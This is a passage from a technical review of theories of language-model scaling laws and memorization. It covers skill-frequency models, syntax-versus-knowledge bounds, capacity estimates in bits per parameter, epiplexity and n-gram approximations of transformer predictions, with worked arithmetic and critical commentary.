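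The Domino model is the extreme case, where each skill is far more frequent than the next. The network learns the skills one at a time and spends the same time on each, so the time to learn n skills is proportional to n, compared with n^(1+α) in the quantization model. The loss therefore falls with the number of training steps S as S^−α in the Domino model and as S^(−α/(1+α)) in the quantization model. The exponent for steps equals the exponent for parameters in the Domino model but is smaller in the quantization model.

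Liu and colleagues compare these predictions with the fits to the Chinchilla runs. The original fit gave exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, which favours the quantization model. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues raised the data exponent to about 0.37, which is closer to the Domino model. Because refitting changes which model the exponents favour, the comparison is weak evidence for either. The Domino model's premise is also hard to reconcile with a power law, because with α = 0.08 the thousandth skill is only 0.1% more frequent than the next one. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

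Liu and colleagues also studied networks with more skills than dimensions. The directions for different skills then have to overlap, so progress on one skill can help or harm another. They simulated 1,000 skills whose frequencies fall as 1/k, which corresponds to α = 0. The quantization and Domino models both predict that the loss would then not fall with size as a power law. In the Geometry model, it fell with an exponent of about 0.34, the same as in the Chinchilla fit. The simulation shows that when skills interfere, the exponent of the loss can differ a great deal from what the frequencies alone would give. The match with Chinchilla could easily be a coincidence, since it is a single number from a toy model.

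### Repeated data and the size of the tail

Text is running short relative to computing power, so researchers increasingly train models on the same text several times. They can use these runs to test another consequence of the theory. If networks learn discrete skills, a larger dataset must lower the loss less for a very small model, which has no room for the extra skills the data would teach. In the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, a larger dataset lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model.

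Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four datasets of 100 to 400 million unique tokens. The benefit of more data did grow with the size of the model. They compared several formulas, including one that follows from the quantization model if model size and data jointly limit the number of skills:

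L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

where U is the number of unique tokens. Their own formula, SoftQ, adds a constant ρ for how sharply the tighter of the two limits takes over:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

| Formula | Constants to fit | Error on all 20 runs | Error in predicting the runs with 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Quantization model | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
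| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The errors are root-mean-square differences in loss. The ranking was the same on another research group's runs. This is the best quantitative support for the quantization model among the tests described here, since its formula had half the error of the Chinchilla formula with one fewer constant. But the result supports the idea that model size and data limit the same quantity more than it supports the idea that this quantity is a number of discrete skills, because any theory with such a shared limit would predict a similar interaction. The models were also small by current standards.

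The SoftQ fit implies an α of about 0.14, which is one of several incompatible estimates. The tail calculation is extremely sensitive to the choice:

| Where α comes from | α | Reducible loss left after 1,000 skills | After a million skills | Factor by which skills must grow to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the Pythia models | 0.08 | 55% | 32% | 5,800 |
| SoftQ fit | 0.14 | 34% | 13% | 130 |
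| Sizes of the gradient clusters | 0.24 | 17% | 3% | 18 |
| Chinchilla fit | 0.34 | 8% | 0.8% | 8 |

Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of the irreducible loss. Michaud and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss itself, which assumes that the irreducible loss is zero. The estimate is 0.31 nats per token in SoftQ and 1.69 in the Chinchilla fit. Treating more of the loss as irreducible makes the rest appear to fall faster and the tail look smaller. The 32% in the first row therefore depends on the assumption that a good enough model could predict new text perfectly, so it is not a measurement of how much of the loss lies in the tail.

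### A separate term for syntax

Even an exact value of α would not show how much of the loss comes from general rules. Suppose that α is 0.08 and a network has learned a million skills. If the 1,000 most frequent skills are rules and the rest are stored facts, rules account for 66% of the fall in loss. If instead one in ten skills at every frequency is a rule, rules account for 10%. Both cases give the same loss curve, because the formula contains only the frequencies of the skills.

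*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does separate general rules from memorized content. It treats a language model as part of a method for compressing text. The compressed file has to contain both the model and whatever the model fails to predict, so something is worth storing in the model if it saves more bits than it takes up. A fact that takes 30 bits to store and saves 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits, each time it comes up has saved more than it takes up by its fifth use. A grammatical rule that helps in most sentences reaches that point almost at once. As the limit on the model's size rises, an ideal model would therefore learn syntax first, then common facts, then rarer ones.

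Pan and colleagues make this precise with the syntax-knowledge model, an idealized account of how text is generated. Each sentence starts with a piece of knowledge. That knowledge determines which of a fixed set of syntactic patterns puts it into words. The number of syntax parameters stays the same as the amount of text grows, but the supply of knowledge is unlimited.

The knowledge follows a Pitman–Yor process, which textbooks usually explain with a restaurant. Each table stands for a piece of knowledge and each customer for one mention of it. Suppose that n − 1 customers already occupy K tables, with N_k of them at table k. The next customer joins table k with probability

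(N_k − δ) / (n − 1 + β)

and starts a new table with probability

(β + δK) / (n − 1 + β)

where δ, between 0 and 1, and β are constants. With δ = 0.5, β = 1 and three tables of 5, 3 and 2 customers, the next customer joins them with probabilities of 41%, 23% and 14%, and starts a new table with probability 23%. Popular tables keep growing and new ones keep appearing. In the long run, the frequency of the k-th most popular table falls as k^(−1/δ), which is a long tail.

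Pan and colleagues then bound the reducible loss of the best possible predictor after N sentences. Leaving out logarithmic and constant factors, the bound per sentence is

d_knw / N^(1−δ) + n_s d_syn / N

Here d_knw is the number of parameters that describe one piece of knowledge, and n_s d_syn is the total number that describe the syntax. With δ = 0.7, a hundredfold increase in data divides the syntax term by 100 but the knowledge term by only 4. If the two terms start out equal, the knowledge term then makes up 96% of the bound.

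The knowledge term closely resembles the quantization model. When 1/δ = 1 + α, the frequencies in the two theories match, and the knowledge term falls as N^(−α/(1+α)), exactly as the loss falls with data in the quantization model. Pan and colleagues also include a syntax term, which the quantization model lacks.

Their result for model size leaves out syntax because networks learn it much faster than facts. It describes how an ideal model with room for C bits would divide them among the facts. Common facts get the most bits, rarer ones get fewer, and facts below some frequency get none, however often they appeared in training. This differs slightly from the quantization model because a network can store a fact more or less precisely, but the loss again falls as C^−α.

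Most of the tests use artificial biographies in which some people appear far more often than others. Larger networks learned facts about rarer people, in the order the theory predicts. A network with 7.2 million parameters never learned facts that appeared fewer than 508 times, no matter how long it trained. When everyone appeared equally often, the power law disappeared. As model size increased, the loss barely changed at first, then fell sharply and levelled off.

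Pan and colleagues also trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and again found power laws in model size and data. They infer that the frequencies of facts in this text fall with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5 by comparing the power-law exponents with those from the artificial runs. α would then be between 0.35 and 0.5, which is above all four values in the last table. These models also had a frequency cutoff for factual questions, and the cutoff was lower for larger models.

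These tests support the idea that models learn frequent patterns first, but none of them measures how much of the loss on real text comes from syntax and how much from knowledge. The closest evidence is from the artificial runs, where the loss fell early in training for common and rare people alike. Pan and colleagues interpret this as the phase in which the model learns syntax, but learning anything that applies to everyone, such as that birthplaces are cities, would have the same effect.

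The division also assumes that only knowledge has a long tail, but rules can be rare too, such as the grammar of a language with 5,000 speakers. A language model learns these rules late, and under the syntax-knowledge model, the resulting fall in loss would count as knowledge. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that real text contains kinds of knowledge other than facts and suggest adding reasoning to the model. Until someone does, the theory can't be used to argue that late improvements in loss consist mostly of stored facts, because it already assumes this.

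### When ignoring rare examples costs accuracy

Vitaly Feldman showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that a learner sometimes has to store something it has seen only once to achieve good accuracy. He studied classification, where each input has a correct label. By his definition, a learner has memorized the label of a training example if it is much more likely to get that label right with the example in its training set than without it.

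Suppose that the training set has n examples and that the learner can't work out the label of a rare kind of input from the other kinds. Each kind that comes up once in training and that the learner nonetheless gets wrong adds to its expected error on new data. The increase, compared with the best possible learner, is at least

τ₁ = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)]

where p is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind of input. This is simply the expected frequency of a kind of input, given that it came up exactly once.

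The error added by ignoring examples that appear only once in training depends on how frequent their kinds are in the underlying distribution. If a training set has a million examples, 200,000 of them are the only one of their kind, and those kinds typically have a frequency of one in two million, ignoring all of them adds 200,000 × 0.0000005, or 10 percentage points, to the error. If they are outliers with a frequency of one in a billion, ignoring them adds only 0.02 points. The learner can't distinguish the two cases from the examples, since each kind appears once in both. When the distribution has a long tail, with many kinds of input at frequencies around 1/n for a training set of n examples, the learner does best to fit all the examples that appear once, including those whose kind will never come up again.

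Several conditions limit what Feldman's result implies for language models. It concerns labels and error rates, not next-token probabilities. It doesn't apply if a general rule gives the right answer for the rare case, and it is weaker if many of the labels are wrong. It also assumes that the learner has enough capacity to store everything. Pan and colleagues find that a learner with limited capacity does best by leaving out the rarest facts. The two results are compatible, since storing a rare fact can be useful but less useful than storing something else.

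The argument supports memorizing facts more strongly than memorizing exact text. A minor official's birthplace that appears once in the training data may well come up again, but probably not in the same sentence, so memorizing the sentence adds little beyond the fact. The theorem does not give the share of a language model's loss that such facts account for.

### Power laws without a tail of skills

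Older work derives power laws without assuming discrete skills. *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) treats learning as approximating a smooth function on a d-dimensional space. A network with N parameters can divide this space into roughly N regions, each of width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear function within each region, its error is proportional to the square of the width. The excess loss is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.083 would require about 48 dimensions, and 0.34 about 12.

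On this account, a larger network makes finer distinctions everywhere instead of adding items to a list. The account fits the gradual improvement that Michaud and colleagues saw on most tokens, but it explains the tokens whose loss dropped suddenly less well. It also doesn't obviously explain how a network learns isolated facts. Marie Curie's birthplace, for example, isn't a smooth function of her name that a network could estimate from the birthplaces of similar people.

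*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, 2025) proposes a more recent rival theory, in which features are still discrete but their frequencies matter much less. Language models represent far more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. In a space with m dimensions, the squared overlap between two random unit vectors averages 1/m. If this interference causes most of the reducible loss, the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of distributions of feature frequency, including some without a power-law tail. When designers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as about m³, so the exponent for parameters would be about 1/3, close to the Chinchilla value. The measured exponent would then mostly reflect how features overlap inside the network and give little information about how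 many rare patterns the text contains.

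## Measuring stored content in bits

A model that has stored content from its training text predicts that text better than other text of the same kind. Several studies measure this advantage in bits and compare it with the network's capacity. This helps estimate how much the model has stored, which the shape of a loss curve doesn't show.

### Information about a dataset and about its source

A compression method called arithmetic coding can turn any language model into a file compressor. A token to which the model gives probability p takes up −log₂ p bits, so the model's total loss on a passage, in bits, is the length of the compressed passage. Morris and colleagues define memorization in these terms. Let X be the dataset, Θ the process that produced it and Θ̂ the trained model. Everything the model contains about the dataset is

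mem(X, Θ̂) = H(X) − H(X | Θ̂)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the dataset and H(X | Θ̂) is the uncertainty that remains once the model is available. Part of this information is about the process, such as the grammar of English, and would help equally with any other dataset from the same source. The rest is unintended memorization:

mem_U(X, Θ̂, Θ) = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

This is the number of bits the model adds for someone who already has a perfect description of the process. Generalization is the first quantity minus the second.

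These definitions average over many possible datasets and models, but a researcher usually has only one of each. Morris and colleagues therefore switch to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. No algorithm can compute it exactly, so they approximate it with compressed lengths. For a passage x, a trained model m and a reference model r that stands in for the true process, the estimate is

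unintended memorization of x ≈ log₂ max{m(x), r(x)} − log₂ r(x)

If the reference model compresses a passage to 200 bits and the trained model compresses it to 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits. If the trained model compresses it to 230, the estimate is zero, because the compressor can always use whichever model compresses the passage more.

The choice of reference model affects what counts as memorization. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues use either a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset or an "oracle", the model with the lowest loss, which may be much larger. Anything the reference model predicts well counts as generalization. This would include Marie Curie's birthplace, since any large model trained on web text has learned it. Unintended memorization is therefore narrower than stored content, because it covers only what is specific to one training set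 and excludes widely known facts that can't be derived from general rules.

### Filling a network with random strings

If the training data is random, there is nothing general to learn, so every bit the model saves in encoding the data must come from memorization. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on datasets of different sizes. Each model stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of stored bits levelled off at a maximum, which is their estimate of the model's capacity.

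Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little usable storage. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. As a check, Morris and colleagues fixed the number of sequences and varied their length from 4 to 256 tokens. Their capacity estimate predicted the number of stored bits with an average error of 1.7%.

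The figure is technically a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the best way to pack the weights. But the training was unusually favourable to storage. A model with 6.9 million parameters had a capacity of about 25 million bits, enough for 36,000 sequences. Over a million training steps of 2,048 sequences each, it would see every sequence in a dataset of that size about 57,000 times.

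Other experiments give lower figures:

| What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Random token sequences, very many exposures | 3.6 |
| Made-up facts, 1,000 exposures each | 2 |
| Made-up facts, 100 exposures each | 1 |
| Random sequences, in a small add-on to an existing model | 2.0 |
| Random labels | 0.8 |

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) recounts the figures for made-up facts, which come from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. The add-on is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) calls its estimates lower bounds, partly because training was short and partly because the measure ignores sequences that an adapter has learned only in part. In some runs, the adapter learned the overall statistics of random tokens but brought no training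 sequence below 704 bits, so its measured storage was zero. The last row comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which applied the method of Morris and colleagues to its own family of transformers and got 0.78 or 0.83, depending on how it fitted the line.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter as a refinement of the earlier 2, and derives a range of 2 to 4 for factual storage. I don't think that's right, because the two experiments used different content and different amounts of training. Capacity per parameter seems to depend on both, so 3.6 is better seen as what a small GPT-2-style network can hold under near-ideal conditions.

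### What happens with real text

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, after removing all duplicates. Unintended memorization first rose with dataset size, as it had for random strings. Once the dataset contained more information than the model could hold, memorization fell, and the model's predictions on new text improved.

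Around that point, they also observed double descent, in which the loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and then dropped rapidly. One explanation they suggest is that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, and this shared information helps it predict new text.

Part of the measured fall in memorization could come from the measure itself. Suppose the oracle compresses a passage to 200 bits, and a small model that has stored nothing about it needs 240. If the small model then stores 30 bits about the passage, it needs 210, which is still more than the oracle, so the estimate of its memorization is zero. Morris and colleagues point out that a small model trained on a lot of text does worse on average than a larger oracle. Such a model can therefore retain passage-specific information that the estimate misses.

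The test for verbatim recitation gave a clearer result. With a very small training set, a model could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate on unseen passages, so the general predictability of text can explain the remaining successes. This result applies to text without duplicates, but ordinary training data contains many duplicates.

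The passages with the rarest words tended to be the most memorized. In a model with 20 million parameters, 17 of the 20 most memorized passages contained text in languages other than English, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. Most of the dataset was English, so the model had little opportunity to learn general rules for these languages, and storing a passage was probably the only way to predict it well.

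### Two thousandths of a bit per token

A model's capacity limits how much it can lower its average training loss by memorizing specific passages. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens but don't calculate this limit. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.0019 bits per training token.

For comparison, take a loss of 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token, which is a round number chosen for illustration. Other assumptions about capacity give these results:

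| Bits per parameter | Total capacity in bits | Bits per training token | Relative to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 billion | 0.0004 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 16 billion | 0.0011 | 0.04% |
| 3.6 | 29 billion | 0.0019 | 0.07% |
| 16 | 128 billion | 0.0085 | 0.3% |

The last row assumes that the model stores 16-bit weights and uses every bit for memorization, a limit that no training method could exceed. Even at that limit, content that the model can use only once, in the passage where it learned it, accounts for a tiny part of the model's performance on its training text, so uncertainty about the 3.6 figure hardly matters.

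This bound assumes that passages are independent, so it doesn't apply to repeated content. Real training sets contain many copies of licences, famous speeches and website boilerplate. The copies add almost no information to the dataset, but each one counts towards the average loss. Storing a software licence that takes 2,000 bits saves 20 million bits if the licence appears 10,000 times in the training data.

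Facts can be reused even more, since they also help in new wordings. To lower the loss by 10%, or 0.29 bits per token, a model that had filled its 29 billion bits of storage would have to save about 150 bits for every bit stored. If each fact took 30 bits and saved 6.6 bits per use, the model could store 960 million facts, and each would have to come up about 680 times on average. Those uses would make up 4% of the training tokens. Nobody has measured these averages, but the arithmetic shows that facts could lower the loss considerably even if storage is severely limited.

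A model's limited storage restricts how many rare facts it can memorize. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

Applying the 3.6 bits per parameter to an 8-billion-parameter model also means extrapolating to 400 times the size of the largest network in the random-string experiment. Morris and colleagues state that their results are specific to their setting and may not hold for other datasets, architectures or training methods. They did test larger models indirectly, by using capacity relative to dataset size to predict how reliably a model's loss on a passage shows whether the passage was in its training data. On their measure of reliability, guessing scores 0.5 and near-perfect detection scores close to 1.

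| Model | Predicted score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 124 million parameters | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 124 million parameters | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million parameters | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Morris and colleagues describe the predictions as generally within 1.5 points, but one is off by 9 points. The results still support the idea that the ratio of capacity to data matters for models with well over 20 million parameters. They are weaker evidence for the value of 3.6, because the formula has three other constants that the researchers fitted to data.

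### A language whose rules are known

With real text, the reference model is an imperfect substitute for the true process. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial language. The language has 60 words, 10 in each of six categories (A, B, C, D, E and U). Every sentence has one word from each of A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and a U word at the start or the end.

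A model that has learned nothing treats all 60 words as equally likely and needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per sentence. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorized no particular sentences needs log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits, one of which is for the position of the U word. Learning the grammar therefore saves 14.51 bits per sentence, and Wang and colleagues mark this baseline as −14.51. A model that compresses its training sentences further than this must have stored information about which sentences were in the training set.

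There are 100,000 possible combinations of A, B, C, D and E words. Wang and colleagues trained three small transformers on 50,000 of these combinations, each with every possible U word in both positions, and kept others for testing. They tracked the models over a million training steps.

Early on, the curves for training and held-out sentences fell together towards the baseline of −14.51 in all three models, so the models learned the grammar before they stored much about individual sentences. The smallest model then stayed near the baseline on both kinds of sentence. In the middle model, training sentences went below the baseline and held-out ones gradually rose above it, and this gap was much wider in the largest model. By the end, the average held-out sentence ranked below about 88% of the training sentences in the middle model and nearly 100% in the largest.

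A model that had stored this language's training set perfectly would spread its probability over a million sentences and need 19.93 bits for each. Memorization can therefore save only 1 more bit per training sentence after the grammar has saved 14.51. But recording whether each of the 100,000 combinations was in the training set takes about 100,000 bits of storage, whereas the grammar has a very short description.

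Comparing this with the capacity estimate of Morris and colleagues is instructive. The parameter counts below are rough estimates from the published dimensions.

| Model | Parameters | Capacity at 3.6 bits each | Gap between familiar and held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 2,000 | 7,000 bits | very small |
| Middle | 30,000 | 110,000 bits | moderate |
| Largest | 200,000 | 750,000 bits | large |

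The smallest model has room for only 7% of the list, the middle one has barely enough room, and the largest has plenty. The capacity estimate thus fits the pattern well, even though Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against Morris and colleagues' account of learning.

Wang and colleagues read the account by Morris and colleagues as saying that models memorize until they are full and only then begin to generalize, but Wang and colleagues' own models generalized from the start. Morris and colleagues mainly compare models after training on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues follow one dataset throughout training. A network could learn general patterns first on any dataset and then store the individual examples if the dataset is small enough, which would produce both sets of results.

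Storing examples also seems to have damaged the general rule. In a second artificial language, words of category M always preceded words of category N. Wang and colleagues averaged the internal vectors for all M words and gave the model the result as an artificial word. After 300 training steps, their largest model treated it as an M word and predicted an N word next. Much later in training, the model gave N words very low probability after the artificial word, although it still handled real M words fairly well. Those runs lasted up to 500,000 steps on only 8,000 training sequences. Large language models are trained on much more varied text, with far less repetition, so the same damage may not occur in them.

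### Invented events

Artificial grammars contain no facts in the usual sense. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model to invent 100 events, with made-up people and places, and to write 15 documents about each in styles such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They also generated questions about the events and kept those that the model couldn't answer without the documents. Since the events never happened, a model should have no information about them before it trains on the documents.

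This design let the researchers test recitation and facts separately. To test recitation, they gave a model the beginning of a document and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. To test facts, they used multiple-choice questions. They trained the models on batches of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

Conditions that favoured recitation were not always good for learning facts. The dataset includes structured fact sheets, which list the people, places and times of each event. When Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, trained on these sheets, its loss on them fell almost to zero, but its accuracy on the questions improved less than with any of the other training sets, including documents in varied styles. There were also fewer sheets, so the model trained on each one more often, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of repetition and style.

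The most important test withheld every document about a third of the events. If training adds separate facts to a model, accuracy should rise mainly on questions about the events it read about. Llama 3.1 8B instead improved almost equally on both groups:

| Questions about | Number of questions | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% |
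| Withheld events | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The gains were 13.4 and 12.9 points, and with this many questions the half-point difference could easily be chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the improvement "leaky" and conclude that the model learned mostly general features of the invented documents, with individual facts contributing little or nothing.

Such features might include the kinds of names and phrases that the generating model tends to use. Flaws in the questions could also explain some of the gain. For example, "Western and Eastern" was one of the choices in almost a third of the questions, and a model can improve by learning never to pick it. When the researchers left out the questions where the model had stopped choosing this answer, it had learned 21% of the questions it could have learned about training events and 19% of those about withheld events, still a small difference.

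Studies that inject new facts into a model need a control such as the withheld events, because training on a set of facts also teaches the model what such facts tend to look like. Without that control, a reader might have attributed the whole 13.4 points to stored facts.

### A two-part code for the training text

Another way to count bits is to ask how much of a dataset's information belongs in the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the two-part code, which contains a predictor and whatever it fails to predict, as does the compressed file that Pan and colleagues describe.

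They add a limit T on computing time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the dataset X within this limit, let P* be the one with the shortest total code:

P* = argmin_P { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The two parts then have separate names:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), the amount of structure an observer with limited computing power can extract. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable to that observer. A million fair coin tosses have an H_T of about a million bits and almost no S_T, because the best program is very short and gives heads and tails equal probability. A million alternating ones and zeros have very little of either.

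Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. Writing out a network's weights would greatly overstate its information content, and they instead estimate the length of a code for the training process that produces the weights. The simpler of their two methods uses the loss curve:

S_T ≈ Σ_i [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)]

where Z_i is the i-th training example, P_i is the network just before it trains on that example and P_M is the final network. The sum is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. If a network trains on a billion tokens, with an average loss of 4.0 bits per token during training and a final loss of 3.5, the estimate is 500 million bits. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give a bound on the difference, and it doesn't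 guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

The other method, requential coding, gives an explicit code. A student network trains on text that a teacher network generates. The sender and the receiver both have the current student, so the sender only has to transmit the information by which the teacher's predictions differ from the student's:

S_T ≈ Σ_i KL(P_i^teacher ‖ P_i^student)

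The receiver can then repeat the training and obtain exactly the same student. This method is typically 2 to 10 times slower than the loss-curve method, and its estimates are usually several times smaller, but the two rank datasets similarly.

Finzi and colleagues applied requential coding to web text, records of chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information in each. Text had the most structure and images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as exact pixel values.

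They also derive a formula for the structure in a dataset of D tokens when computing power is unlimited and the loss follows a Chinchilla-type law:

S_∞ = β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β)

B and β are the constants in the data term B/D^β of the loss formula. With the original Chinchilla fit (β = 0.28, B = 411), a trillion tokens contain about 100 billion bits of structure and 2.7 trillion bits of entropy, so structure is 3.6% of the total. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues (β = 0.37, B = 2,085) gives about 70 billion bits of structure, or 2.5%. Both results are calculated from published constants using the loss-curve method, which tends to give the higher estimates.

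Structure can contribute a lot to prediction even when its share is only a few percent. A predictor that treats all tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 as equally likely needs 16.6 bits per token, compared with 2.7 here. Relative to that baseline, each bit of structure in the first calculation saves about 140 bits in encoding the text.

### Why structure includes stored facts

Under this definition, S_T can include memorized content as well as general rules, so the split between S_T and H_T doesn't separate rules from everything else. The earlier table lists a million random birthplaces at 10 bits each. If a dataset mentions each person's birthplace five times, encoding the five million mentions without the table takes 50 million bits. Adding the table makes the program 10 million bits longer but lets it predict every mention perfectly. The shortest code therefore includes the table, and S_T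 rises by 10 million bits although the dataset contains no new rule.

If each person came up only once, the table would cost as much as it saved, and the birthplaces would belong to H_T. The boundary between structure and entropy thus depends on whether information is worth reusing, whatever its kind. Unintended memorization divides the same content differently:

| Content of the training text | Does it count as unintended memorization? | Part of the two-part code |
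|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | no | structure |
| The capital of France | no, if the reference model has it | structure |
| A licence with thousands of copies | no, if the reference model has it | structure |
| An unpredictable detail that appears once | yes, if the trained model stores it | entropy |

Dividing rules from stored facts requires separating the first row from the second, and neither method does this. The syntax-knowledge model of Pan and colleagues has a separate term for facts, but only because the division is one of the model's starting assumptions. Splitting S_T in a real network would require evidence about the weights, for example from edits that suppress recitation.

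H_T also includes the output of some rules. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks random to anyone without its starting value. An observer with limited computing time can't discover the rule, so nearly all of the output counts as entropy. Finzi and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks on cellular automata, which repeatedly update a row of cells according to a simple rule. The networks had to predict the row after 48 updates. One rule, rule 30, produced a lot of entropy and no measurable structure, although it can be fully described in one byte.

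Another of these rules, rule 54, produced a lot of structure. A network without enough computing power to simulate every update had to rely on shortcuts, learning many separate regularities about the patterns that move through the row and collide. Finzi and colleagues then let some networks work through the intermediate steps. Above a certain amount of training compute, these networks suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, and their estimated S_T dropped abruptly.

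## Predicting text, and the model, from counts in the training corpus

Researchers who have a model's training text can count what follows each phrase, then test how well these counts predict new text and the model's own predictions. If a table of counts predicted new text as well as the model does, there would be little need to explain the model by anything more general than lookup.

### Looking up a context

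An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. The simplest n-gram model estimates the probability of token t after context C as

P(t | C) = count(C followed by t) / count(C)

Suppose that a new sentence begins "The weary violinist". With made-up counts, and ignoring capital letters, there are several ways to look up the next word:

| Rule | What it looks up | Occurrences | Followed by "played" | Followed by "sat" |
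|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the full context | the weary violinist | 0 | – | – |
| Back off by one word | weary violinist | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Back off by two words | violinist | 1,000 | 240 | 30 |
| Drop "weary" | the violinist | 400 | 120 | 20 |
| Mask "weary" | the (any word) violinist | 250 | 90 | 10 |

The full context never occurs in the training corpus, so it gives no prediction. Backing off removes the earliest words until the remaining context does occur. Here it stops at "weary violinist" and gives "sat" a probability of 100%, based on two sentences. Dropping removes a word and joins the words on either side, while masking keeps the word's position but allows any word there. Dropping and masking both make "played" the most likely next word, with probabilities of 30% and 36%.

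Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how often rules like these match a transformer's predictions. He used contexts of up to seven tokens and several hundred rules from three families. The first family only shortens the context, the second can also drop tokens from the middle, and the third can also mask tokens. He tested a 160-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

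For each token of held-out text, Nguyen computed the model's prediction and every rule's prediction, and chose the rule closest to the model. The measure of closeness was the largest difference in probability on any single token. He then checked whether the chosen rule and the model had the same most probable token:

| Rules available | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
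| Longest matching context only | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best of the shortened contexts | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Also dropping tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Also masking tokens | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The first two rows draw on the same counts, because backing off to the longest match always uses one of the shortened contexts. Choosing among those contexts after seeing the model's answer raises agreement by about 9 points. The later rows add better rules but also more candidates to choose from, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

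Nobody could use the chosen rules to predict text without first running the model to find out which rule to use at each token. Naming one of several hundred rules can take 8 bits, which is more than the Wikipedia model's entire loss of 2.26 nats, or 3.3 bits, per token. Nguyen acknowledges this limitation and calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation.

Agreement on the top token also doesn't measure a share of the loss. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5 and a rule gives it 0.05, the two agree as long as both give every other token a lower probability, but the rule's loss on "Warsaw" is 2.3 nats higher. If the right token never appears in that context in the rule's counts, the rule gives it a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Agreement is probably also most common on easy tokens, which contribute little to the loss. If 78 tokens in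 100 have a loss of 0.2 nats each and the other 22 have a loss of 4 nats each, the 78 account for only 15% of the total.

Nguyen also measured how much probability would have to move to turn the best rule's prediction into the model's. With all the rules available, the average was 27% on TinyStories and 39% on Wikipedia. By this measure, the rules match the model less well than the agreement rates suggest, even though choosing the best rule after seeing the model's prediction improves the match.

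### One formula for a whole model

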